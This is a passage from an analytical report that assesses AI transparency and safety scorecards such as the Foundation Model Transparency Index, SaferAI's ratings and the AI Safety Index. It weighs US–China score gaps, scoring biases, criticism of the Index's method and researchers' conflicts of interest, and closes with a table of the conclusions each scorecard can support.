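| All except IBM and Writer | 7 | 31.4 | 29 | 2.4 |
| Only those with team-prepared reports | 3 | 24.7 | 29 | −4.3 |
| Team-prepared reports, without Midjourney | 2 | 30.0 | 29 | 1.0 |

Two companies account for most of the American lead, but the type of report matters even more. Reports prepared by the companies themselves averaged 54 points, while those prepared by the index team averaged 25. Six of the nine American companies wrote their own reports and neither Chinese company did, so the headline comparison is between a mostly cooperative group and one that did not participate.

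Among companies with team-prepared reports, the Chinese average is higher than the American one, but this does not show that Chinese companies are more open. The American average covers only Anthropic, which scored 46 points, and Midjourney and xAI, which scored 14 each. Anthropic scored far higher than both Chinese companies, and leaving out Midjourney, which makes images, would put the American average above the Chinese one.

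Chance could easily produce such a result, since five of the ten possible pairs of these five companies average 29 or more. The Chinese companies also had an advantage unrelated to nationality, because both of their flagship models have open weights and all three American ones are closed.

The reversal does undermine the headline gap, though. If American companies were generally more open, they should also lead among companies that did not write reports, and there is no sign of that. The 14-point gap was already weak evidence, because 15 of the 55 possible pairs of the eleven American and Chinese companies average 29 or less.

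The wider comparison between American companies and all others is just as fragile. The four companies from outside the United States averaged 35.5, which is 7.5 points below the American average. Excluding IBM reduces the American lead to 1 point, while excluding AI21 Labs instead raises it to almost 18.

### Are companies that decline to report less open anyway?

Comparing only companies with the same type of report could hide a real difference, because companies that decline to write a report seem to publish less in general. In the researchers' test of six indicators that depend on public material, companies that wrote reports averaged 4.6 points and the others averaged 3.5.

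This evidence is stronger than it first appears, because all 13 companies earned the points for a change log and terms of use, and only the other four indicators (training code, open weights, a model's visible reasoning and guidance on responsible use) distinguish between them. On those four, reporting companies earned about 65% of the points and the others about 38%. That 27-percentage-point gap is nearly as large as the 29-point gap in total scores. But four indicators are far too few to show that the gap in total scores is due entirely to openness and not partly to the extra information in company-prepared reports.

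The totals by group of indicators suggest a mixture. Non-reporters earned about a quarter as many points as reporters on inputs, and a little over half as many on the model and its use. Roughly 11 of the 29 points come from inputs, where companies often revealed facts that no outsider could have found, and the other 18 come from areas where more of the answers were already public.

DeepSeek and Alibaba must each have earned three or four of the test's six points. Both have open weights, a change log and terms of use. Neither earned the points for training code or guidance on responsible use, and their results on visible reasoning are unclear. They therefore look typical of the companies that did not write reports. Their low totals probably reflect some real reluctance to disclose, but the US companies Midjourney and xAI were at least as reluctant.

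### What could the researchers have missed in China?

Wan and colleagues concede that their English searches may have missed Chinese material, and their trial of an AI search agent gives a rough idea of the problem. The agent and the human searchers found different amounts of information on 32 indicators for Alibaba, compared with an average of 21 for the six companies. The agent found more on 14 of the 32, all of them about use and impact.

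Language is only one possible reason. The figure for DeepSeek was 20, slightly below average, and Alibaba is a much larger company, with many more product pages to search. The extra material seems to have earned few points, since Alibaba still scored zero on usage data, impact and monitoring. But the agent and the people used the same kinds of sources, so the trial could not detect documents that both missed.

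The researchers also concede that some of their questions may assume Western forms of oversight. The five indicators that seem most open to this criticism cover work with governments after release, commitments to governments, government contracts, whistleblower protection and legal protection for outside researchers. If DeepSeek and Alibaba had earned all five points, their average would have risen to 34 at most. That would still be below the American average, even with IBM excluded, so such a bias could explain only part of the headline gap.

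The problem would be worse for a government-run institute. TII, for example, belongs to the government it would mainly be making commitments to, so it is hard to see what it would disclose under commitments to governments.

### Do the scores reflect what companies do?

The Index gives points for published statements without checking whether they are true, so a score can change while a company's conduct stays the same. For example, most of the American companies had made security commitments to the Biden administration, including one to protect model weights from theft. According to an earlier study cited by Wan and colleagues, 11 of the 16 companies that signed these commitments had published nothing about protecting model weights by the end of 2024. In the 2025 Index, 8 of the 13 companies earned the point for disclosing such measures, partly because the questionnaire prompted some of them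 to describe security they may already have had.

Scoring a company on one flagship model of its choice creates another gap between its score and its conduct. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* acknowledges that it could not verify whether the chosen model was the company's most important one, or which model the company was running behind its online service.

IBM deserves credit for explaining how it built Granite 3 8B, and its 95 points show that full disclosure is possible. But IBM spent about $10 million on the model, a small sum by the standards of the leading labs, and it risked much less by disclosing its methods than OpenAI or Google would with their most valuable models.

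SaferAI's ratings of written commitments have a similar limit. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the frameworks may work better for a company's own planning than for helping outsiders hold it to account. Vague wording is one reason, because outsiders cannot show that a company broke a promise to "consider" a pause.

SaferAI's scoring is also harder to test for consistency than the Index's. SaferAI's reviewers checked one researcher's scores instead of scoring independently, so there are no pairs of scores to calculate a kappa from.

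### Do different scorecards agree?

Five companies, all American, have scores from the Index, SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index. The table shows their scores, with each company's rank among the five in brackets.

| Company | The Index, 2025 | SaferAI, 2025 | AI Safety Index, July 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 46 (1st) | 34% (1st) | 2.66 (1st) |
| OpenAI | 35 (3rd) | 33% (2nd) | 2.28 (2nd) |
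| Google | 41 (2nd) | 20% (4th) | 2.01 (3rd) |
| Meta | 31 (4th) | 21% (3rd) | 1.32 (4th) |
| xAI | 14 (5th) | 16% (5th) | 0.65 (5th) |

All three put Anthropic first and xAI last, which is reassuring because they use different questions and raters. But they are not fully independent, because the Future of Life Institute grades safety frameworks on SaferAI's four dimensions and both organizations draw on the same company policies.

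SaferAI rates Meta about one percentage point above Google DeepMind, while the AI Safety Index puts Google DeepMind well ahead overall and slightly ahead on safety frameworks. SaferAI's order depends on how it weights its dimensions. Google DeepMind scored higher on risk treatment, which covers safeguards, and would overtake Meta if that dimension counted for a third of the total instead of a quarter. The two scorecards also used evidence from different dates. SaferAI's ratings alone are not enough evidence that Meta has the better framework.

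DeepSeek's results differ more sharply, and the reason is clearer. In the Index it is 18 points ahead of xAI and one ahead of Meta, but in the AI Safety Index it is behind both. Both results can be right, because DeepSeek earned many of its Index points for technical details about R1, while most of the AI Safety Index concerns safety tests, plans and conduct.

Readers can't check state-backed developers' scores this way. Only SaferAI has scored G42, and it helped write G42's framework. Only the AI Safety Index has scored Zhipu, and neither has scored TII. If one scorecard has misjudged G42 or Zhipu, the other two would not reveal the mistake.

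### Can a company score well without being open?

Soon after the first edition of the Index, Lambert, Gyges and other researchers from the open-model community argued in *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency* (2023) that the Index mostly measures how well a company documents a commercial product. They wrote that a research project can release its model, data and evaluation methods and still score as low as 30%.

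The critics' main example was BLOOM-Z, an open research model. They scored it at 85% in the version of their critique published by EleutherAI, a research group that builds open models. The official score was at least 31 points lower, because Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that no developer in that edition scored above 54.

Part of the difference comes from documents that the critics say the scorers overlooked. For example, BLOOM-Z lost a point for not disclosing who owned the computers used in training, although the project's paper named the owner and its documentation linked to the paper. The critics also counted more than ten questions that made no sense for a freely downloadable research model, such as how many people it affects.

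The Index team told the critics that any developer could earn the user-data points by disclosing that it did not store or sell user data. The critics replied that researchers could not be expected to deny in advance every accusation they might face.

The critics had taken part in the BLOOM-Z project or belonged to institutions that had, so their 85% is not a neutral score. But anyone can check their specific corrections, and several seem right. The episode also suggests that a public research project such as Apertus could lose dozens of points without having hidden anything, if scorers looked for company-style policies and overlooked research papers.

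The critics also objected to generous scoring. GPT-4 earned half the points for methods and basic information about the model, although OpenAI had revealed almost nothing of substance on either. The Index's researchers had themselves described their scoring in 2023 as "quite generous". Later changes address some of this criticism. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 earned none of the four points for model information, and a developer can now earn some points by explaining why it lacks a figure. But open weights are still worth only one point in 100.

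The critics' strongest prediction was that the Index would become "a mostly pay-to-win game", in which companies hire people to write documents that match its checklist. Wan and colleagues agree that scores depend considerably on the effort a company puts in. But money alone doesn't explain the results, since Writer and AI21 Labs scored far above Google, Amazon and Meta, which could easily afford more staff for the task.

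The Index covers five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, and all five ranked between fourth and ninth. Wan and colleagues suggest that these large companies want to avoid a very low rank but have no strong reason to aim for the top. The researchers found no evidence that the Forum coordinates its members' answers.

IBM comes closest to what the critics predicted. Almost all its answers followed the format of the researchers' new sample answers, and its score rose from 64 to 95. Some of that rise probably reflects a better understanding of what the scorers wanted. But a standard format also helps readers, and many of IBM's answers gave information that copying a format could not supply, such as costs and energy use, which most competitors withheld.

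### Do the researchers have conflicts of interest?

The Stanford centre behind the Index has partnerships with Google and with IBM, which came first. Wan and colleagues disclose this and state that the partnerships did not affect the method, scoring or results. Google's score of 41 is some evidence for that, since a general bias towards partners should have helped Google too. IBM would also still be first if it lost 22 points.

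A partnership could still help a company in a less obvious way, by making it easier to ask the researchers what they want. The data do not rule this out. The simplest test would be for people outside Stanford to rescore IBM's report, which is public.

Individual researchers have ties to the industry too. Kevin Klyman, one of the paper's authors, began working at Google in October 2025. Wan and colleagues write that the team had finalised every score before then and that another author reviewed his work. Their timeline is less precise, giving September to December for both finalising the scores and publishing the results. Co-author Percy Liang co-founded the AI company Together AI and consulted for Microsoft until 2023. Sayash Kapoor worked at Meta until 2020, and Shayne Longpre interned at Google in 2022 and 2024.

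The search agent ran on Claude, whose maker, Anthropic, was one of the companies it investigated. It found extra information about Anthropic on 13 indicators, exactly the average for the six companies, so it does not seem to have searched harder for information about Anthropic. People made all the final scoring decisions.

Wan and colleagues published the 2025 paper in a peer-reviewed journal, *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, in 2026. Journal reviewers can catch problems with a method, but they would not normally rescore 1,300 judgements. A more useful safeguard is that the Index publishes its rules, evidence and reasons. In the first edition, Stanford CRFM said it was disclosing how it chose, weighted and scored the indicators because indexes have known limits. The critics needed this information to challenge BLOOM-Z's score point by point.

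### Which conclusions can each scorecard support?

On the Index, 10 points is a sensible minimum difference to take seriously, because scores moved by about that much when the companies replied. Even 10 points is too small a difference when only one of the two companies wrote its own report. The other scorecards have no comparable figure, so the table describes their limits in words.

| Scorecard | Reasonable conclusion | Conclusion it cannot support |
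| --- | --- | --- |
| The Index | One company publishes more than another, if they have the same type of report and are well over 10 points apart | American companies are more open than Chinese ones, or a high-scoring company is safe |
| METR's list | A developer had published a safety framework by a given date | The framework is strong, or the developer follows it |
| The Midas Project's tracker | A signatory had or had not kept its Seoul promise in February 2025 | One letter grade's difference is meaningful, or the grade is still accurate |
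| SaferAI's ratings | A framework contains or lacks a particular commitment | A lead of one or two points is meaningful, or an unrated developer is better than a low-rated one |
| AI Safety Index | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are ahead of the other six companies on the evidence its reviewers saw | A small change between editions shows better or worse conduct |
| European Open Source AI Index | Outsiders can obtain more of one model's data, code and weights than another's | The more open model is safer |
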